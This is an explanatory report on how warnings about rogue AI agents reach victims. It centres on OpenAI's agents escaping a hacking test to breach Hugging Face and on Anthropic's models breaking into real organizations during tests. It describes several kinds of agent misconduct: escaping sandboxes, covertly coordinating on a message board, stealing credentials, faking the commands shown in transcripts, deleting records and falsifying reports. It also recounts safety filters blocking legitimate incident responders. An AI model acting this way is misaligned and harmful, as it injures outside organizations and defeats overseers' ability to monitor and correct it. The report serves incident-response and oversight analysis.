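# How warnings about AI misbehavior travel between labs, clouds and infrastructure operators

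## Who has to be warned, and what a warning has to do

An AI agent is a language model that takes many actions through software tools without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write code, order goods and look for security holes. An agent can also break into another company's computers, flood a service with requests or wipe records. The organization that notices is often not the one that can stop the agent, and a third may suffer the harm. Somebody then has to send a warning, which is a message meant to make its recipient act now to prevent or limit harm.

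Computer security and nuclear power have had standing channels for such warnings for decades. The companies that develop the most capable AI models are only starting to build theirs, though they already need them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who can halt a running AI system, reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

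### Five parties around one agent

For example, a medical-supply company might use an agent to arrange deliveries with hospitals. A lab (a company that develops frontier AI models) made the agent's model. The supply company is the deployer, which wrote the agent's instructions and gave it passwords. An ordinary program passes text to the model and carries out the instructions it returns. The program runs on machines the deployer rents from a cloud host, and a software vendor supplied some of its parts. The hospitals are infrastructure operators. One night the agent starts guessing passwords to one hospital's pharmacy system.

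*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes much the same division of control. The cloud provider controls the machines, the model provider the model, the tool providers their own interfaces, and the application's owner the code and the sensitive data. None of them sees the whole agent or can stop all of it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What may carry on anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
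| Lab | Text going into and out of the model, and the customer's account | The model, by withdrawing it or canceling the customer's key | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Deployer | The agent's task, program and tools | The program, its passwords and its access to tools | Scheduled jobs and orders in other companies' systems |
| Cloud host | Which customer rents which machine, and sometimes the model's traffic too | The workload on that machine | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
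| Software vendor | Reports of flaws in its product | The flaw, once customers install a fix | Attacks on every copy without the fix |
| Infrastructure operator | The agent's actions on its own systems, and the addresses they come from | Its own accounts, connections and equipment | The agent, everywhere else |

Perez counts six places where someone can interrupt a running agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Stopping the agent at one place can leave activity running at another, and stopping it cannot recall a sent message or reverse a payment. In Perez's analysis, however, revoking a password or cutting a connection works whatever the model produces, because the model's output is only text until the program executes it, and the program is conventional software. In the hospital's case,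 the most useful person to wake is probably whoever at the supply company can revoke the agent's passwords.

A lab that wants to stop its own model may first have to get a message through to another company, and the stop can cut off more users than it is meant to exclude. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Some customers reached the models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud host, and InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke their access. AWS keeps the models it serves in accounts that its own staff operate, and the models' makers have no access to those accounts.

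Evidence is scattered too. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page sets a default of storing prompts and responses from its strongest models for at least 30 days, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. When customers rent certain OpenAI and Anthropic models through AWS, AWS stores some or all of the traffic for up to 30 days and does not share it with the model's maker, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement, announced in September 2026, that lets a business customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Automated flags go straight to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them. Banks and other regulated firms understandably wanted this for confidentiality. But the only person who reads a flag may then work for the deployer, and whether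 the hospital hears about it depends on that person.

### Six steps, and how a warning stalls at each

Before the hospital can benefit from a warning, someone has to notice the agent's behavior, recognize that outsiders are at risk, decide to tell them, find the right contact, and be believed. Then the recipient has to be able to act. If any one step fails, the work done on the others is wasted. The steps also make it possible to compare events that otherwise have little in common, such as an agent loose in a company's network and an unidentified aircraft heading for a reactor, by how far the message got and what held it up.

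Victims often fail to notice a break-in until somebody else tells them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigated during 2025. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, an outside organization told it in 34%, and the attackers told it in 14%. These shares may not carry over to AI agents, because Mandiant sees the cases that clients bring to it and does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Labs and deployers have a different difficulty, because an agent can drift from its task in small steps that each look sensible. Early notice is at least possible, since Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened.

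Recognizing that an outsider is at risk is hard because the lab sees the model's text but not the world the agent is acting on. A log that contains a script for guessing passwords may not show whether the target is a practice machine or a working pharmacy. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face was reconstructing an attack while OpenAI was separately looking into odd activity in one of its own tests, and that the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

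A company that knows its AI is misbehaving must also be willing to warn others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. The brief is about routine exchanges of knowledge. The fear is probably stronger when a company has to warn a victim, because the warning comes close to a written admission that the company's system is doing damage.

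Suppose instead that the hospital notices first. It has little more than a network address, and nothing in the traffic identifies the lab or the deployer. It can look up which cloud host owns the address and write to that company. AWS accepts reports from anyone, by web form or email, and its *Abuse reporting FAQs* list what to send: times with the time zone, source and target addresses, ports, and log extracts. AWS then works out which customer held the address and notifies that customer, but does not tell the hospital who the customer is. It will mediate between the two, but it shares information only with the permission of whoever controls the machine. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, the notice goes to the email address on the customer's account, and also to a security contact if the customer has named one. If a supply company's account contact left last spring and it has no security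 contact on file, nobody may read the notice.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to a customer's account when the victim has no address for a warning. An authorized body, acting for the victim, plants a distinctive string where the agent will read it, such as an odd reference number in a support message. It then asks the company hosting the model to search a narrow window of its logs for that string. A match identifies the account. Detection was near perfect in tests with operators who were not trying to hide. The company must keep searchable logs and have agreed in advance whose requests to honor. Zero data retention would leave nothing to search, and storage in the customer's own cloud would at least complicate the search.

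A warning that reaches the right contact must also give the recipient reason to trust it. Ignoring it risks a disaster, but obeying too easily is also dangerous. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. People fall for the same trick. If a channel stopped systems without checking reports, attackers could use it to shut down their targets, which is why AWS asks for logs and lets the accused customer dispute the report. These checks take time, and attackers can move quickly. In Mandiant's cases, the median time between one criminal group getting into a network and a second group taking over the access was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

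People planning a warning system can most easily forget the last step. The night clerk who reads the email may have no authority to disconnect the pharmacy system, and disconnecting it may itself do harm if nurses cannot look up doses. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, where operators must shut down in a fixed sequence because an abrupt halt can set off a runaway reaction or a toxic release. So a warning has to leave an infrastructure operator time to shut down safely, or at least give enough detail to block one account and keep everything else running.

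### Warnings, incident reports and information sharing

Most of what AI companies have so far arranged to tell governments and one another is not warning in this sense. In its brief of May 12, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum complains that people use three terms interchangeably, and it distinguishes them by timing, direction, purpose and participants. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in many directions among companies, researchers and governments, for learning and prevention. An incident report is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority, made within a set period after a qualifying event for the purpose of oversight. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, may fall below the reporting threshold, the severity at which the duty to report begins. The Forum would have such cases shared voluntarily.

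The last term, incident response, means containing an incident in real time and recovering from it. The Frontier Model Forum showed slides with the same three-part scheme on May 14, at a workshop on AI incident response run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had invited AI developers, incident responders and critical infrastructure partners, among others, so the invitees included both people who would send warnings and people who would need them.

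A warning fits best under incident response, but it has no row or column of its own in the Forum's scheme. The brief lists lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies as outsiders who might join a lab's response. The organization under attack is not on that list and appears only in a table, under "affected parties". For the hospital, these priorities are backwards, because a warning has to go out before or during the harm, to whoever can stop the agent or protect themselves from it. It works only if the recipient acts on it. One event may well call for all three kinds of message: an immediate phone call to the hospital, a report to the authorities within the legal deadline, and an exchange among labs over the following months about how the agent went wrong.

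An incident report can be filed on time without warning anyone in danger. Say the lab discovers on Monday morning that its model is behind the password guessing, judges the event serious enough to report under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and files with the state's Office of Emergency Services before lunch. The lab has met its deadline, but the hospital knows nothing and the agent is still guessing passwords. Perez points out that SB 53 contains no instruction about what the office should do with the report, and no guarantee that the office has the expertise or legal power to step in. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, raise the same worry, that information may stay inside state agencies with limited authority. The Forum cautions governments against assuming that a duty to report creates a capacity to respond. *Designing Incident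 Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats what happens after a report as a separate design choice from who files and who receives it, so a legislature can write good filing rules without making that choice.

### Taken over, misused, or acting on its own

The hospital's agent may be guessing passwords for one of three reasons. An attacker may have taken it over, using stolen passwords or instructions hidden in something the agent read. The supply company, or someone posing as one, may want to break in. Or the agent may be acting against its operator's intentions, trying to get into the pharmacy system as a shortcut to confirming a delivery.

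Specialists group these cases in different ways. NIST's opening slides at the May workshop listed two planned streams of work, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on misuse and malfunction together. Chocron and colleagues sort by the operator's intent, so they group an honest company's hijacked agent with the malfunctions and treat deliberate misuse separately. Both groupings suit their purposes, but warnings need to keep attacks, misuse and malfunctions separate because the deployer is a different kind of contact in each case.

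If the agent is acting on its own, the deployer is the best party to tell, because the deployer means no harm, has the passwords, and may not know what the agent is doing. AWS's practice of notifying the customer suits this case well. The deployer's reassurances deserve some caution, though, since they may be based on the agent's account of its work. Perez cites an experiment in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and then denied it.

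If an attacker has taken over the agent, the deployer is also a victim and will usually want to help. Calling a known phone number is a safer way to reach the deployer than email, because whoever stole the agent's passwords may be reading the company's mail. Mandiant describes intruders who locked defenders out of their own emergency accounts.

If the customer is malicious, they would learn from the ordinary notice what the hospital had seen and when, because AWS includes the complaint, sometimes with log extracts the victim supplied. Chocron and colleagues' scheme instead requires the model vendor to keep the request secret from the operator while the vendor searches. But the hospital cannot tell the three cases apart, since the failed logins on its screen would look the same in each. It is therefore safest for the hospital to write first to the cloud host, and to the lab if it can guess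 which one, and ask them to look at the account before anyone writes to the account's owner.

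## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: two companies investigating one intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face was in much the same position as the hospital. OpenAI's models had left a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI did not realize its models were responsible until nine days after the break-in began, although people there had seen parts of the agents' behavior since May. It then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. The delay apparently came from OpenAI's slowness to recognize that an outsider was at risk, rather than from any unwillingness to warn.

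Most of the dates of events inside OpenAI come from its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, but the account of who decided what relies largely on OpenAI's own statements. Much of that account is unflattering to OpenAI, which is some reason to believe it.

### What people at OpenAI saw before the intrusion

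The agents in these tests were not supposed to have free access to the internet. They got their software packages from an internal server, and in mid-May some of them began leaving notes for one another on it. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw instances of internet access that the test did not allow. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it or whom it told.

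On the same day, in an unrelated research run, other agents found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. Its report leaves open whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the activity at the time or investigators found it only afterwards. If someone did notice, OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face in May that a lab's agents were using its users' exposed tokens.

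On Saturday, June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the network inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to exploit software flaws. They also saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have considered hacking normal in a hacking test. Tracing the alert to the test made it look harmless, and any lab that tests offensive skills could make the same mistake.

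Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the package server and knocked it out. Responders investigated the next day and found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. Over the holiday weekend, they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the server with new restrictions. OpenAI also reported a flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand what communication between the agents meant.

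Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so the information was already in the company but had not reached the people who needed it. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) pieced together a chronology from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. In that chronology, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages as part of its clean-up after the outage. If so, somebody may have seen the messages without passing on what they contained.

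OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Agents were on the public internet again within about a day, and they soon had a new message board.

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) count these episodes as missed chances to spot the activity, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But apart from the exposed tokens in May, there was not yet much to warn Hugging Face about. On June 27, OpenAI could have told Hugging Face only that one of its tests was behaving strangely. OpenAI needed to pause the test that day, which required the on-call staff to warn their own management.

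### The intrusion and Hugging Face's public notice

The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production servers early on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday, July 13, a little under two and a half days later. By then the agents had taken credentials, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 27, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, because it starts on July 9 with the agents' preparations elsewhere.

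Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack that weekend, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology firm noze. The alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and the company did not connect them while the attack was running. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a person within minutes on any day of the week.

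Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, asked its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for odd activity, and gave a contact address for anyone who thought they were affected. The post was a full warning for those users because it told them what to do. It also covered the people whose exposed tokens the agents had used, so Hugging Face did not have to find each of them first.

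The post was less useful to OpenAI. Hugging Face wrote that the attackers' system appeared to be built on a security-research tool, but that it did not know which model the system used. It thought the model might be a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed, or one the attackers had downloaded. The post listed no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an address or a stolen credential, that let others recognize the same intrusion.

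Hugging Face had such traces by July 20 at the latest, when it told OpenAI that its evidence included the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's own package server. If the July 16 post had included the hostname, somebody at OpenAI might have recognized it within hours. But printing another company's hostname in a post about a crime comes close to accusing that company. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so its name could have appeared in the logs for innocent reasons, or because OpenAI was a victim too.

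A private question would have avoided the problem. Neither OpenAI's report nor the July 16 post indicates that Hugging Face asked one before July 20. OpenAI also does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname, so Hugging Face may have had it for days without understanding what it meant, or may have only just found it.

The authorities did not bring the two companies together. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible, but law enforcement has no role in OpenAI's account of how it found out. California later found that its law did not require the event to be reported, so mandatory reporting would not have connected the companies either.

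### How the two investigations met

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's post, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison dates this contact to July 16.) The exchange looks absurd in hindsight because agents in an OpenAI hacking test had taken over an OpenAI server less than two weeks earlier, and Hugging Face was now describing an attack by agents that seemed to run on a security-research tool. But the people who wrote to Hugging Face may never have heard of the July 5 repair. In a large company, the staff who handle supplier risk and the staff who run model tests may rarely talk to each other.

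Accounts differ on when OpenAI made the link. Patrowl's *AI Agent Incident OpenAI x Hugging Face* (2026), a security vendor's post, relays a Reuters story that OpenAI's security teams made the connection when they read Hugging Face's post on July 16. OpenAI said the story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. The technical report puts the discovery on July 20. If the Reuters version is right, OpenAI knew four days earlier than it admits, but the technical report's version is more credible because it describes step by step how the discovery came about.

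OpenAI says its discovery began at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, with an alert from a monitoring tool that had detected unusual account activity around the package server. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later, and still had no reason to suspect that Hugging Face was involved. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems that Sunday, this alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have taken longer to find out what they were doing.

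While tracing the agents' activity, the responders found an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that Hugging Face could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its own investigators had found that an attacker had taken them. It also recognized the storage account and had the hostname, which meant the two companies had been investigating the same intrusion.

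OpenAI sent Hugging Face two messages, three days apart. On July 17 it asked a general question about its own data, which Hugging Face could answer without learning anything about the attacker. On July 20 it sent specific stolen credentials. The credentials no longer worked, so the message came too late as a warning, but it solved the case because Hugging Face could compare them with its evidence.

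OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its models were probably responsible. In a public post on July 21, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate for the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had found the intrusion into its own systems and ended it six days before that alert. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the two companies' posts as complementary, because Hugging Face had published the victim's view and OpenAI added what Hugging Face could not have known.

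Hugging Face's reaction was friendly when OpenAI admitted that one of its models had caused the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's collaboration. Pressure on OpenAI to explain more came from elsewhere. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. OpenAI released its full report about five weeks after the disclosure.

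| Counting from | Days until July 20 | What an earlier warning could have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| May 26: a team at OpenAI sees forbidden internet access | 55 | OpenAI tightens its tests, and Hugging Face cancels six exposed tokens if anyone has noticed them |
| June 27: on-call staff let the test continue | 23 | OpenAI pauses the test two weeks before the intrusion |
| July 11: the intrusion begins | 9 | Hugging Face cuts the agents off before July 13 |

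An earlier call could have saved less than the nine days suggest, because Hugging Face had removed the agents by the third day. During the remaining week, though, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker would return, and the agents were still active inside OpenAI. (The four days in Perez's account are consistent with counting from Hugging Face's July 16 post.)

OpenAI still needed time after July 20 to stop everything. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model. On July 29 it found another version from the same family and shut it down. A victim who reaches the right lab on the first day may therefore have to wait while the lab searches for every copy.

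### The other parties in the agents' path

Modal is a cloud host where one customer ran an application that executed code sent by anyone on the internet. The agents took over the application on July 9, two days before they got into Hugging Face, and used it as a launchpad. After Hugging Face's July 27 reconstruction named Modal, Modal said in a statement that nobody had compromised its platform or the isolation between its customers. The agents ran their code inside one customer's container, through an entry point that the customer had left open to the public without a login. Modal says that entry points are never open like this by default, and that the agents affected no other customer's work.

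That is a reasonable defense of the product, but it doesn't address what Modal could have seen or passed on as a cloud host. If Hugging Face had traced part of the attack to Modal's machines during the weekend and complained, as AWS invites victims to do, Modal could have closed the application the attack was launched from. But if Modal had only forwarded the complaint to its customer, it would have reached another victim, who knew nothing about OpenAI's involvement. Chocron and colleagues' scheme for tracing an agent goes through the model's host instead, which in this case was OpenAI itself.

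In their published accounts, neither OpenAI nor Modal gives a date when anyone told Modal or its customer. OpenAI quotes Modal's assurance about its platform, but the same words appear in Modal's public statement, so the quotation does not show when the two companies first spoke.

The position of Organization 1 is even less clear, because OpenAI has not named it. The agents had found a password for one of its users in an archive of leaked text, and from July 9 to July 13 they used that user's account to store stolen credentials and attack files. OpenAI has found no harm to the service beyond the misuse of this account. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI started what it calls a controlled process to preserve the account's files and remove them from public view. Presumably someone at Organization 1 had to be told, but OpenAI does not say who or when.

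On July 28, OpenAI updated its disclosure to say that the agents had used four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The agents had used one of the four as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI wrote that it would continue to notify the owners of the services directly, which implies that it had already told some of them. The names of the services and the dates of the notices are not public.

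The person whose password the agents used finds out only if the owner of the service passes the message on. The holders of the two accounts that the agents only read depend on this most, because nothing in their accounts will have changed and they are unlikely to notice on their own.

### Models that refused to help the investigators

After stopping the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events using leading AI models hosted by other companies. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the filters cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

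Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. The company ran it on its own machines and finished in hours work that it would have expected to take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one, and says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

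It is unclear whether the refusals delayed the discovery of OpenAI's role. The analysis was far enough along by July 16 for a public post, and Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost. A smaller company without its own powerful computers would probably have lost more. Such a delay would also affect others, because a victim has to extract the indicators of compromise from its logs before it can share them.

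OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which lets approved defenders use its models' hacking skills to improve their own security. This helps Hugging Face with the next attack. Outside investigators working at OpenAI's offices had the same problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's cyber filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave the reviewers access to a model without the filters, which the reviewers call crucial to their work. They could ask for the exception in person, but a company under attack on a Saturday needs someone at the lab who can approve it that day.

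### What the outside review covered

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They read agents' messages and around 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 or later. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. So METR makes no finding on why the on-call staff let the June 27 run continue, or why news of the message board did not reach the leaders.

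The reviewers' findings bear on how early someone could have noticed the agents' activity, since there were already many messages to read more than two days before the break-in. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message and had written over a thousand messages. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They often reasoned in plain words that what they were doing was out of scope, and then did it anyway.

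However, no person could have read it all, so the reviewers had to give most of the reading to AI agents. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Some of the evidence in the transcripts was also false. The agents under investigation had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions. The ones the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. A lab that wants to tell a victim exactly what an agent did would still have to check its own records against the victim's.

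The agents could have raised the alarm themselves. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website that draws on METR's material, quotes three agents that considered warning humans about what they were seeing. METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried.

METR took no payment, apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The reviewers acknowledge considering whether a harsh report would discourage other labs from letting outsiders in, and say this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Jackson and Ford found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident itself. Their criticism seems fair on the question of warnings, since no outside reviewer has publicly examined the decisions of May 26, June 27 and July 5.

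### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read its models' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and wants to extend this to all work in which a model has access to tools. The monitors look for deception, attempts to get around safeguards, data theft and similar behavior. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

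OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That might have been too late for Modal's customer, whose application the agents had taken over about two days before the break-in. OpenAI also claims only that its team would have been alerted. When a tool raised an alert on June 27, people investigated it correctly, but the test continued.

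The rule about pausing is therefore the more important change, because staff now need a reason to let a test continue. It will work only if they do not treat "this is just the hacking test" as proof of a false alarm. OpenAI seems aware of this danger and is writing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which responders saw in June. The new protocol will also name the teams that must take part in a response, so if one shift discovers a message board, the people in charge should learn of it.

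The plan offers much less to outsiders. OpenAI intends to settle who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate", which it lists alongside pausing work and isolating systems. There is a 30-minute deadline for pausing a test but none for telling a victim, and no rule on whether to tell the service, the account holder or both. The published plan also has no step for a situation like that of July 16, when another company announces an attack by unknown AI agents and a lab has to ask whether they could be its own. Other labs did review their past tests after the incident. If OpenAI had had a standing rule to compare such announcements with its running tests and offer the victim a few traces to check, the two companies could have joined their investigations on July 17, when they were already in contact.

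## Anthropic's review of past tests: warning organizations that had noticed nothing

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for cases in which Claude, its family of models, had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found suspicious records the same day and stopped all its cyber tests. By July 24 it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. It notified all three organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

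Hugging Face had detected its intruder and removed it, but the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach on July 27 had noticed nothing. They would probably never have learned that Anthropic's model had broken in if the company had not chosen to tell them.

### Evidence that nobody had read

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, each a single attempt by a model at one test, and found six that had gone wrong. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests, supplied the environments. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection.

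Four of the six runs affected the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others on the internet, and broke into one company's web application. In the sixth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

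The models had often written down what was happening. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that the system was real, then continued the attack. The research model worked out that it was inside an unrelated company's cloud account and stopped. Both observations were logged, and if anyone had been reading the logs, they could have called the victims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, some time after the tests, and that its monitoring was weakest for tests in other companies' environments.

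Irregular could also have caught the problem, since its network logs would show traffic to a third party's website. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed their records more thoroughly. Because the model was at one company and the test machines were at the other, each may have assumed that the other was monitoring the tests.

Anthropic lists Irregular among those it notified on July 27, four days after it had stopped its own tests. It says the two companies carried out the review together, so they may have been in contact earlier. An early warning would have been useful because Anthropic could stop only its own tests. If Irregular was using the same set-up for another client, those tests could have continued over the weekend. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) quotes Irregular thanking Anthropic for its "collaboration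 and transparency". Irregular is also running its own investigation.

### Three months to notice, three days to tell

Anthropic says the earliest of the three incidents happened in April but doesn't give the day, so the first victim waited between 88 and 117 days for a notice. Once Anthropic had identified the incidents, it took three days, including a weekend, to notify the victims.

| Event | When it happened | First attempt to tell those affected | Delay |
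|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the three incidents | April | July 27 | 88 to 117 days |
| Malicious package | July 18 | July 27 | 9 days |
| Fourth incident, found later | January | Between August 1 and September 9 | 182 to 251 days |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July 25 to 28 | By August 4 | 10 days at most |

OpenAI was quicker at this last step, contacting Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. Anthropic's weekend delay probably did little harm compared with the months before it, and the agents had already stopped. The notices were still urgent, because anyone else could have used the same openings as Claude until the owners closed them. Claude had got in through weak passwords, pages that required no login and, in one case, a debugging page that displayed credentials.

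### The third organization

Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organization when it published its review on July 30. It has not said which one this was or why it got no answer. Organizations often don't reply when researchers they don't know write to them about security holes, and an email from an AI company saying its model hacked them looks a lot like a scam.

In a longer report on September 9, Anthropic wrote that it had "notified all affected parties". The third organization may well have answered by then, but the wording doesn't establish that. In July, Anthropic had said that it notified all three organizations on the 27th, and in the next sentence that it had been able to reach only two. The difference matters because an organization that hasn't read a warning can't use it to fix the vulnerability.

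It is also unclear how much the notices contained. In July Anthropic described the worst break-in as the theft of credentials and access to a database. In September it added that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If Anthropic learned of the deletions only during the longer investigation, the affected organization needed a second notice, because without one it would not have known to look for a backup of the deleted records.

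The September report also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model attacked outsiders after it could not abort its task. This matters for test design because a working way to abort could also page a person. Anthropic's first search had missed the incident. To publish quickly, the company had used AI agents to pick out the relevant records, and they overlooked a batch of tests that also had internet access.

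Anthropic found that batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed OpenAI's incident. METR's review therefore led to one more warning before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic does not say whether it found milder cases that warranted warning an outside organization.

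METR's agreement with Anthropic initially lasts eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. This access is broad enough for METR to examine how Anthropic handled the notices, a subject its review at OpenAI did not cover. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

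### The package that ran on 15 systems

The Mythos 5 incident had more victims than the other two, and they were harder to find. The model came across setup instructions that told a fictional company's programmers to install a package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into that company's systems.

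In this case a public warning about the package, called mlflow-ui, went out almost at once. The warning was *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages. Its listed publication time is 11:43 UTC on July 18, about 16 minutes after the package appeared and five days before Anthropic began its review. The entry describes what the code collected and lists the addresses it sent the data to. Nobody reading it could have known that an AI company's test was responsible.

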